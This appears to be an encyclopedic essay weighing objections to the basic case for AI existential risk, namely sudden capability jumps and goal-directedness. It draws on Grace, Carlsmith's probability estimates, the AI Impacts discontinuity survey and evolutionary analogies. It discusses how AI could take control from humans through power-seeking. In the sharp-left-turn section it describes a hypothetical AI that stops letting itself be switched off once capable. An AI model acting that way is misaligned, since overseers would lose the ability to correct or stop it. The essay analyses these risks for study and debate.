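# Objections to the basic case for AI existential risk: sudden progress and goal-directedness

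## The basic argument and the two assumptions in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future in some other way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines existential risk in general to include both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A world where people survive but machines have permanently taken over every important decision might well count under the second part of this definition.

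The most discussed argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") is, roughly, that very capable AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad for humans, and that the systems will be able to get their way. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, set out this "basic case" step by step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), then listed the gaps she saw in it. She based her version of the argument on her reading and many conversations with people who worry about AI. The two assumptions critics dispute most are that AI abilities will jump suddenly and that advanced systems will be goal-directed in a dangerous sense.

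### The three premises

By "superhuman" Grace means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her version of the case has three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it from humans.

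Grace lists three reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. First, goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because a customer can give them an objective and leave them to work out the steps, which a person would have to do for a less goal-directed system. Second, machine learning may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Third, a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent, so a slightly goal-directed system may gradually become more so. Arguments of this third kind are called "coherence arguments".

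The argument that the goals will be bad starts with the difficulty of finding good ones. Nobody has a usable way to specify what humans want to a machine. Goals close to human ones may not be good enough either, partly because very different goals all give a system reasons to gather resources and control (instrumental convergence), and partly because human values may be "fragile", so that a slightly wrong copy produces a future worth almost nothing. Bad goals that are useful for a while are easy to find. Grace's example is an AI that aims only to maximise a company's revenue. It might earn the company a profit for some time before it had the influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Even someone who had found an acceptable goal wouldn't know how to give it to a system, since training may produce goals other than the ones developers trained for.

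An AI system is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Definitions differ in detail, and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), collects several, some about a system's goals and some about its behaviour. He points out how little they require. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It is therefore easy to grant that AI will probably be misaligned to some degree, but this does little to show that AI would leave the universe empty. Grace's second premise requires severe misalignment.

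Grace describes two routes to the loss of control, and the argument needs at least one of them to be possible. On the rapid route, superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly, either because it is extraordinarily skilled at things like technology design and scheming or because it improves itself until it is. On the gradual route, AI systems come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, which they can get more easily than humans because they are more intelligent.

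### Where the argument came from

The idea about speed is the oldest part of the argument. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion", in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

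The worry about values came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field of AI alignment, argued in 2009 that value is fragile. If a machine's picture of what people want left out one ingredient, such as boredom, he argued, the machine might prefer a future that repeats a single perfect moment. Grace isn't persuaded. She writes that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but image generators that learn from examples almost never leave out the nose. Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard wording in 2012 and argued for the danger at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

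### What a sudden jump would add

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, complained in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that discussions of takeoff conflate several things. A fast takeoff takes little calendar time, while a discontinuous one goes much faster than anyone would have predicted by extending the past trend.

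A discontinuity is a single advance that moves some measure of progress far above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years that advance would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score had been rising by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, the new system represents ten years of progress. Progress can also be fast without a discontinuity. If an ability has doubled every three months for years and continues to do so, it will grow 256-fold in the next two years without departing from its trend. A jump worth decades of progress might still leave AI well short of human ability if the field had been moving slowly.

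Carlsmith also treats concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor far ahead of everyone else, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement by improving AI research, as separate ideas. A takeoff could be fast without being either. For example, in what Bostrom calls a "hardware overhang", plenty of computing power already exists when the right software arrives, so progress is fast even without a feedback loop.

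In Grace's version, sudden progress matters mainly to one of the two routes to losing control, the rapid one. A sudden jump makes that route much more plausible, since humans would meet a far more capable system before they'd had any practice with slightly weaker ones. Even then, a jump isn't strictly necessary, because Grace allows that a mind only mildly beyond the human level might be able to come up with some highly destructive idea. On the gradual route, AI systems could end up in charge without any jump, by gaining a little more of the world's money and influence each year.

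Evidence that technologies rarely advance in sudden jumps therefore weakens the argument from sudden progress but not the one from gradual progress. Anyone who relies on the gradual argument, though, has to explain why greater intelligence should win in the long run against money, allies, legal rights and social standing. Grace says she knows of no reason to think it must.

Carlsmith thinks people associate existential risk with dramatic takeoffs largely because the earlier literature focused on them. His own argument doesn't assume any of them, but he still thinks speed matters because a rapid rise in capability would leave less time to learn from smaller failures and correct them.

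### Three senses of "goal-directed"

The assumption about goals is more fundamental than the one about sudden progress. If superhuman systems have no goals, the second premise, that their goals would be bad, does not apply to them, and neither does the third, which concerns what systems with bad goals would do with power. The argument therefore depends on what "goal-directed" means, and people use the term in at least three senses.

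In the behavioural sense, a system is goal-directed if it reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances, whatever its internal workings. A thermostat manages this in a small way. So, awkwardly, does a forest fire, which spreads fairly robustly and isn't trying to do anything. (Carlsmith credits the example to Grace.)

A utility maximiser is a much stricter kind of agent, one that always takes the option with the highest expected value on one fixed scale, given its beliefs about the world. The calculation is intractable, as Grace notes, so real agents, including humans, can only approximate this behaviour to varying degrees.

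A system can also have an internally represented goal, meaning that something inside it represents an outcome and it chooses actions by working out which ones lead there. Carlsmith's similar notion of "agentic planning" means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but not thermostats or fires. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex and flexible strategies, is a planner, because it may or may not represent the long-term consequences of its actions. He accepts anything close enough to planning to justify the same predictions, and explicitly doesn't require the system to maximise expected utility.

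Grace objects that the argument may shift from one sense of goal-directedness to another. Economic pressure most directly favours the behavioural kind, because customers pay for results. But the second premise is easier to support if systems maximise utility, since a maximiser has reason to seek control of anything that affects its score. Between the two, she thinks there could be "weak pseudo-agents", systems that promote an outcome without searching for new ways to reach it or making themselves more consistent. An internally represented goal doesn't guarantee trouble either. In Grace's example, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources to invest in better chess.

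Grace tests how much these details matter by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the basic case. Corporations pursue goals, their goals clearly differ from human goals in general, and they can do things vastly beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. One might answer that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them somewhat, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument then needs to include those points. That seems right, and it makes the argument depend heavily on how capable and coherent AI systems turn out to be.

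Grace returned to the argument with Nathan Young in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). They summarized it in four steps, beginning with humans building "agents", and didn't mention speed. It was one of ten arguments, and some of the others, such as the worry that AI will hasten the development of other dangerous technologies, don't involve an AI with bad goals. Refuting the basic case therefore wouldn't show that AI is safe.

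### Carlsmith's estimate, worked through

Philosophers often discuss an argument closely related to the basic case, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a leading version and assigns a probability to each premise. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced (better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking), capable of agentic planning, and strategically aware, meaning that they can model what gaining power would do for them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

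| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
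| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The agency assumption mainly affects the second row, the incentive premise. Carlsmith put it at 80%, leaving 20% for the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't that useful, for instance because collections of specialised systems can do the work. If the right figure were 40%, the total would also halve, to about 2.6%. A sceptic would have to put the premise below 2% to bring the total down to 0.1% this way alone. A sceptic might reasonably lower the next row too, since a flawed system is less likely to look attractive when few people want that kind of system. Carlsmith makes this adjustment in a shorter version of the argument that omits the incentive premise, where he puts the alignment premise at 35%.

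A sudden jump has no separate row. It mostly affects the fifth, because a slower takeoff gives a better chance of containing the damage before it spreads. Someone who expected a very abrupt takeoff and raised that row to 80% would get a total of about 10%.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat all these numbers as very tentative. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, applied the same framework with his own figures for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he then raised to about 4%.

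Eli, in *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, also objects to the method. He thinks the breakdown may bias people towards low answers because it treats catastrophe as requiring a long chain of steps. One could also ask what has to go right before catastrophe becomes extremely unlikely, and that chain might be long too. Carlsmith had already conceded part of this. Catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so he regarded the product as a lower bound and thought he would probably add a percentage point or two.

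In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 to above 10%. In November 2025, he explained his move to the AI company Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. The later estimate has no 2070 deadline, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

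Grace gave no figure in her 2022 essay. She called her conclusion a guess, made before she had reviewed other people's arguments, and it is milder than her long list of gaps might suggest. She thought enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely".

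## How often technologies jump: the AI Impacts survey

If technologies have rarely made large jumps in the past, that's some reason to doubt that AI will make one. AI Impacts spent several years checking how often such jumps happen. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 case studies, on subjects as varied as bridges, book production and superconductors.

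### How to measure a jump

For each case, the researchers chose a measure of progress, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected historical figures for it. They then calculated how many years each new record would have taken at the earlier rate of progress and subtracted the years that had actually passed. For example, if the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it arrived 95 years early.

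AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it is worth ten to a hundred years of progress and "large" if it is worth more than that. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. Both that judgment and the choice of curve are subjective. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers usually chose between a straight line and an exponential, and also decided how far back the current trend began.

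Nuclear weapons are a good example. An explosive's power for its weight is usually measured by the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the work of one kilogram of it. According to the round figures in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven, which would have needed about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years. Assuming linear rather than exponential progress would make the jump far bigger (about three million years on Grace's round figures), but it is large on any reasonable curve.

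Computer chess is at the other extreme. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a 2007 jump in the best chess program's rating, equal to slightly more than five years of earlier progress. The group's later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the notable jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. By either estimate, the jump is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. It is noticeable only because the rest of the curve is so smooth.

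### The ten large jumps

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Many of these jumps are doubtful because the earlier data are sparse or erratic. For example, two obscure cotton gins from the 1700s appear as jumps of over a thousand years each, quite possibly because records of earlier gins are poor. Only ten events produced jumps that AI Impacts considered both large and robust.

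| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
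| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

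Four of the ten jumps concern crossing the Atlantic, and their cause is fairly clear. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed couldn't count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. The plane that crossed in 1919 went around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Ballistic missiles are a clearer example, because a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at something like 7,000 knots to get across. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds climb could have seen that jump coming.

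Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both followed discoveries in basic physics. The Paris Gun and the Great Eastern seem to have been built more because someone wanted an extreme object. The Germans apparently wanted the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and it had little other use. Isambard Kingdom Brunel apparently thought a ship about five times as heavy as any before it was a good idea, and the Great Eastern ran at a loss for years.

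Across the wider set, including the doubtful cases, jumps were much more common in measures of particular product features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Fifteen trends had a sharp and lasting change of pace, up or down, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump in AI would be a warning of more fast progress.

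Many famous inventions didn't count as jumps. Penicillin produced no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that did much to set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of trend, though there were only two years of contest results to compare it with. AlexNet and chess were the only AI cases in the survey.

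### The inference to AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. AI Impacts argues that because large jumps are rare, anyone who expects one around the arrival of AGI needs a reason to think AI is different from other technologies. The group examined eleven proposed reasons and found none convincing, though it called the matter an open question. Two of them, the arguments from human evolution and from AI improving itself, need evidence from outside the history of inventions.

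The "one algorithm" argument is that intelligence may be conceptually simple, so researchers might find the key idea in a single step and gain an enormous amount at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things before and large jumps have still been rare. Anyone who claims that intelligence is simpler than all of those needs to show why. Deep learning may also already be the one algorithm, in which case the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would ordinarily suggest steadier progress. The answer is reasonable but rather thin, because it relies on the overall rate of jumps and doesn't compare simple inventions with complicated ones. Grace's 2020 update still listed as an open question whether jumps come more from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress".

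According to the "deployment scaling" argument, the first human-level system would be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so the world could go from having none to having a huge number almost overnight. AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. Nearly every product takes much more effort to design than to reproduce, and software is the extreme case. A better audio player spreads to many machines, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse player. Copying can therefore amplify a jump that has already happened, but it doesn't create one. This seems right, provided slightly worse AI systems exist and are already widely used.

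The "starting high" argument is harder to dismiss. The first example of anything starts its own trend at some level above zero, and sometimes that level is high. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that size from much smaller ones. The first AGI might likewise start out very good at something important. AI Impacts replies that if the new ability mattered, people would already have been pursuing the same end by other means. The jump would then show up in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and jumps in broader measures are rare.

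Some new kinds of technology do start with a jump, though. The transatlantic telegraph started far ahead of the existing record on a measure people cared about, the time it took to get news across an ocean. The first plane and the first missile to cross an ocean also started far ahead on such measures. AI Impacts had said it would find the argument more compelling if history showed that valuable technologies tended to start high. Its own list of ten now includes at least a few that did, though these cases don't show that AGI will start high too.

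A related worry is that steady technical progress could cross a threshold at which its value shoots up. AI Impacts answers with an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The resulting gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons fit this argument fairly well. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce (in 2014 dollars), against roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT itself. With development costs included, the early bombs averaged about $111,000 per ton. These figures are rough, but they show no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar.

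Two things weaken the example. Cost per ton leaves out the cost of carrying the explosive to its target, where power per kilogram matters most. More importantly, spending can only produce smooth progress towards a valuable technology if people know about it. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally didn't think it possible, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that nuclear weapons were already worth building when people discovered them. The economic argument is therefore more reassuring about AI if companies can already see the route to AGI and are already paying to pursue it.

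### How low is the base rate?

AI Impacts (2018) called the rate of large jumps "extremely low", and kept the phrase when it updated its page of arguments in May 2020. A month earlier, Grace had written that jumps were more common than she previously thought, "though still not that common". How common they look depends heavily on the measure. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but 32% of trends had one at some point, and about 14% of all the progress in a trend came from them. The last figure seems the most relevant to AI, because the question is whether AI will pass the human level during a jump. The chance that any given level of progress was reached in a jump is roughly 14%, which is low but not extremely low.

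All of these figures are probably too high, because AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. A sample chosen this way is likely to contain a larger share of jumps than a random sample of technologies. The group acknowledges this and describes its results as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged each one mostly by reading its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, as big. People arguing about AI takeoff have often started from about 5%. But he guessed that only four of the 12, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test of being large and robust,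 which is not far from the usual figure. He then raised his estimate for AI to about 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 may have been a jump, and said he hadn't done so in a principled way.

Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his measurements are looser. He counts the transistor as a big jump because of the MOSFET, a type he grants was worse than the existing kind in its first years. An AI Impacts researcher replied in the comments that the group had studied eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in only three, though Sempere had rated nearly all eight as plausible big jumps. The researcher also pointed out that some of the categories are very broad. Something in the history of aviation was likely to jump at some point, and something in AI probably will too. But a jump in AI could be harmless, such as a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer.

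The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of cases. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for large ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship. A feedback loop in AI research might produce a similar curve, and a researcher who fitted a hyperbola to it could report no discontinuity while AI was improving explosively.

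Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look small in fields that move quickly. A commenter on Sempere's post argued that discontinuities in AI investment are unlikely. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, the commenter imagined a secret American project costing about $1 trillion, and calculated that this ten-thousandfold leap would equal slightly under four years of progress at the rate AI computing was then growing. That is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but most people would presumably want to know about a secret project ten thousand times larger than any other, whether or not it counted as a discontinuity.

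### Smooth measures and abrupt consequences

Yudkowsky's main reply to this kind of evidence is that progress can be smooth on a graph and still have abrupt consequences. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's debate with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Later, once people know what to measure, they can draw a graph on which the two years look the same.

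Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a physical example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a lump of uranium, each neutron released by fission leads, on average, to some number of further neutrons. The reaction dies out if that number is just under one and runs away if it is just over one. Adding uranium raises the number smoothly past one, and nothing unusual happens to any individual atom. A trend line for AI may be just as reliable, but it doesn't show where the important threshold is.

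A commenter on Sempere's post went further and called the question of continuity almost useless for thinking about AI risk. The commenter argued that one can make anything look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it would be better to ask how a development looked to the people it affected. For example, the growth of large ships may have been gradual for European shipbuilders but was presumably sudden for the Aztecs.

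These points are good, and they limit what anyone can conclude from the survey. Most of its trends concern objects and materials, and Grace thought too few concerned whole industries or society at large to say much about those. So the survey provides little evidence about how suddenly the consequences of a technology arrive. But the possibility of a threshold isn't evidence that AI has one, and not every threshold is sharp. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* compares an AI's ability to outwit humanity with a chess rating, where steady gains produce an S-shaped rise in the chance of winning. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. If a player starts 400 points behind and gains 200 points at a time, their expected score rises from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%.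 This reversal is quick, but an attentive opponent would notice it before it was complete.

We can't tell from the history of ships and bridges whether AI is more like the chess player or the lump of uranium, because that depends on facts about intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the best evidence for a sharp threshold is the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

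## From ape to human: what evolution says about sudden gains

Humans and chimpanzees differ little biologically. Matching stretches of their genomes are about 98.6% identical, according to Sandwalk's *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025). Their brains have mostly the same parts, though the human brain is around four times the size and has a larger prefrontal cortex. Yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do. Humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks and stones.

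People who expect sudden gains in AI reason from this roughly as follows:

1. The step from a chimpanzee-like brain to a human one was small compared with all the brain evolution that came before it.
2. The resulting increase in power over the world was enormous.
3. So a small improvement in a mind can sometimes bring a vast increase in power.
4. AI may reach a similar point, in which case a system only slightly better than the last one, or than people, could be vastly more powerful.

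A bigger brain doesn't always have this effect. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relates Yudkowsky's argument that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, without very dramatic results. AI developers might likewise make their models a hundred times larger every few years and get modest improvements each time except one.

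Alexander also tries scaling evolutionary time to the history of AI research, which he dates from 1955. If brains have been evolving for 500 million years, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. He admits the comparison is very forced.

### Did brains get harder to improve?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more effort each improvement in intelligence required than the one before. If the effort grows tenfold each time, an AI that tries to improve itself will soon get stuck. He sees no sign of such growth in human evolution, where the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million.

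One could object that these species are arbitrary markers, or that selection for intelligence later became much stronger, so that the second step involved more selection than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearer a fitness advantage of *s*, meaning 1 + *s* times the average reproductive success. It has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If improvements to the brain had become ten times less valuable as brains got better, the same mutation would have had a 0.6% chance and needed 8,750 generations. Evolution would then have been very slow relative to the few hundred thousand generations that separate humans from chimpanzees.

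He draws a similar lesson from the brain's energy consumption, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had been of little use, a mutation that made the brain more efficient should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy, but brains grew instead. He concedes that some of the benefit may have come from competition for mates, where seeming slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a disproportionate advantage that a machine working on a scientific problem doesn't get.

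Engineers can also plan ahead, unlike natural selection, so he expects each step to be easier for them. If they needed eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. If the AI then took over improving AI, its gains should compound.

This is decent evidence against a barrier just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what lies above that level, where there is no fossil record. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and infers that selection for sheer brain size hasn't been strong in recent evolutionary history. He also acknowledges a selection effect, since planets where intelligence proved too hard to evolve have nobody to study their fossils.

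### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky had already argued for a very fast takeoff in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. A book by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects the exchange, along with a live debate from 2011 and the 2013 paper. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, it might become superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies and no single project comes to dominate. He still expected growth to speed up greatly, and Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson projected that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year.

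Much of their disagreement was about which history to learn from. Hanson compared AI to past changes in the rate of economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons work well for things that closely resemble earlier ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping, but badly for something new. He saw a sure sign of trouble in everybody picking a different "obvious" comparison, and wanted to reason about the causes of growth in intelligence instead. Alexander finds this fair enough, but notes that Yudkowsky still often brought up chimpanzees, and thinks someone who gives up analogies should stop doing that too.

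### Evolution wasn't trying to build scientists

Paul Christiano made the best-known objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Alexander quotes at length. He argued that natural selection hardly rewarded chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there was little pressure to get better at them, even if a few simple changes would have made chimpanzees far better. Human ancestors then happened to enter circumstances where these abilities helped them reproduce, and the easy improvements came quickly.

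Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has never had a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump is possible only because nobody had been trying to sell anything. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as they become available, and usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

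AI Impacts makes the same objection and infers that one could build a recognisably humanlike mind with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, only somewhat worse at everything. Applying similar reasoning to hardware, it argues that if adding computing power alone brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it long before they reached the human level.

Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" now that people are deliberately trying to build general systems. But human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, not for nuclear engineering, and they still turned out to be general enough to build reactors. He sees no reason to assume that AI must pass through a stage where it has most of the generality but only a tenth of the impact.

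Alexander thought Christiano had the better of this exchange, and he seems right. Christiano's objection removes most of the reason to expect a jump in the abilities developers are working on. It is less reassuring about other abilities, because it also holds that features nobody is optimising can change very fast. A company that trains a model to write software may get smooth progress in software but have no particular reason to expect smooth progress in the model's ability to manipulate people.

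### Was it intelligence at all?

Another objection is that humans don't owe their power to individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between him and Alice, who shared and accumulated what they learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for a similar view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

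If that's right, the third step of the argument is wrong as it stands. A slightly better brain produced a species that could accumulate knowledge, and that species then took tens of thousands of years to get to the Moon. Grace adds that a mind twice as clever as any human could buy a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone else has, but wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though it recruited John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived.

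Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013. He argues that culture and intelligence depend on each other, since chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also suggests that humans may have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge. People pass on what they know slowly and badly, through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy a skill exactly or run thousands of duplicates of their best researcher. He concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, in which case humanity has already had most of the benefit. But he notes that the printing press, which only improved knowledge sharing, seems to have brought greater returns than writing did.

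Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which might leave them in a stronger position than the simple story about brains implies. She doesn't claim that the cultural explanation makes AI safe, but it does make a single system slightly cleverer than a person look much less alarming, and a large population of systems that share what they learn look more alarming. Such a population's power will depend partly on the jobs, money and legal rights people give it, and people can withhold those, at least at first.

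### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the same history to predict that some AI will eventually start working well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Humans did something similar when they reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn" and expects the good behaviour that developers trained into the system to break down when it happens.

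He models the breakdown on what happened to reproduction. Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes through their own offspring or those of relatives. It did so by giving them hunger and a liking for sex, because apes couldn't reason about genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they kept the old desires rather than adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

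Soares thinks this happened for a general reason. Accurate thinking helps with almost any task, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. Training pushes less strongly towards the developers' goals, because a system can think equally well while pursuing other goals. He imagines a company that trains an AI, in a range of video games, to let certain characters switch it off. The training seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to see that it will achieve more of whatever it wants if it stays on. It then stops letting the characters switch it off.

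He admits that he is stating this position more than arguing for it. He also admits that people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance warning he expects is evidence they have already seen. He says a technical understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind.

### How AI training differs from evolution

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) replies that human progress accelerated because of an inefficiency in evolution that AI development doesn't share. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy.

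An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but nearly all of what it learns is lost when the animal dies. Only small changes in the species' genes carry over. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a twenty-year generation, while evolution updates the genes once. Culture let humans keep some of what their brains had learned. Even if they kept only one part in 10,000, knowledge would have started to build up around 100,000 times faster than before. That acceleration did not require a sudden improvement in the brain itself.

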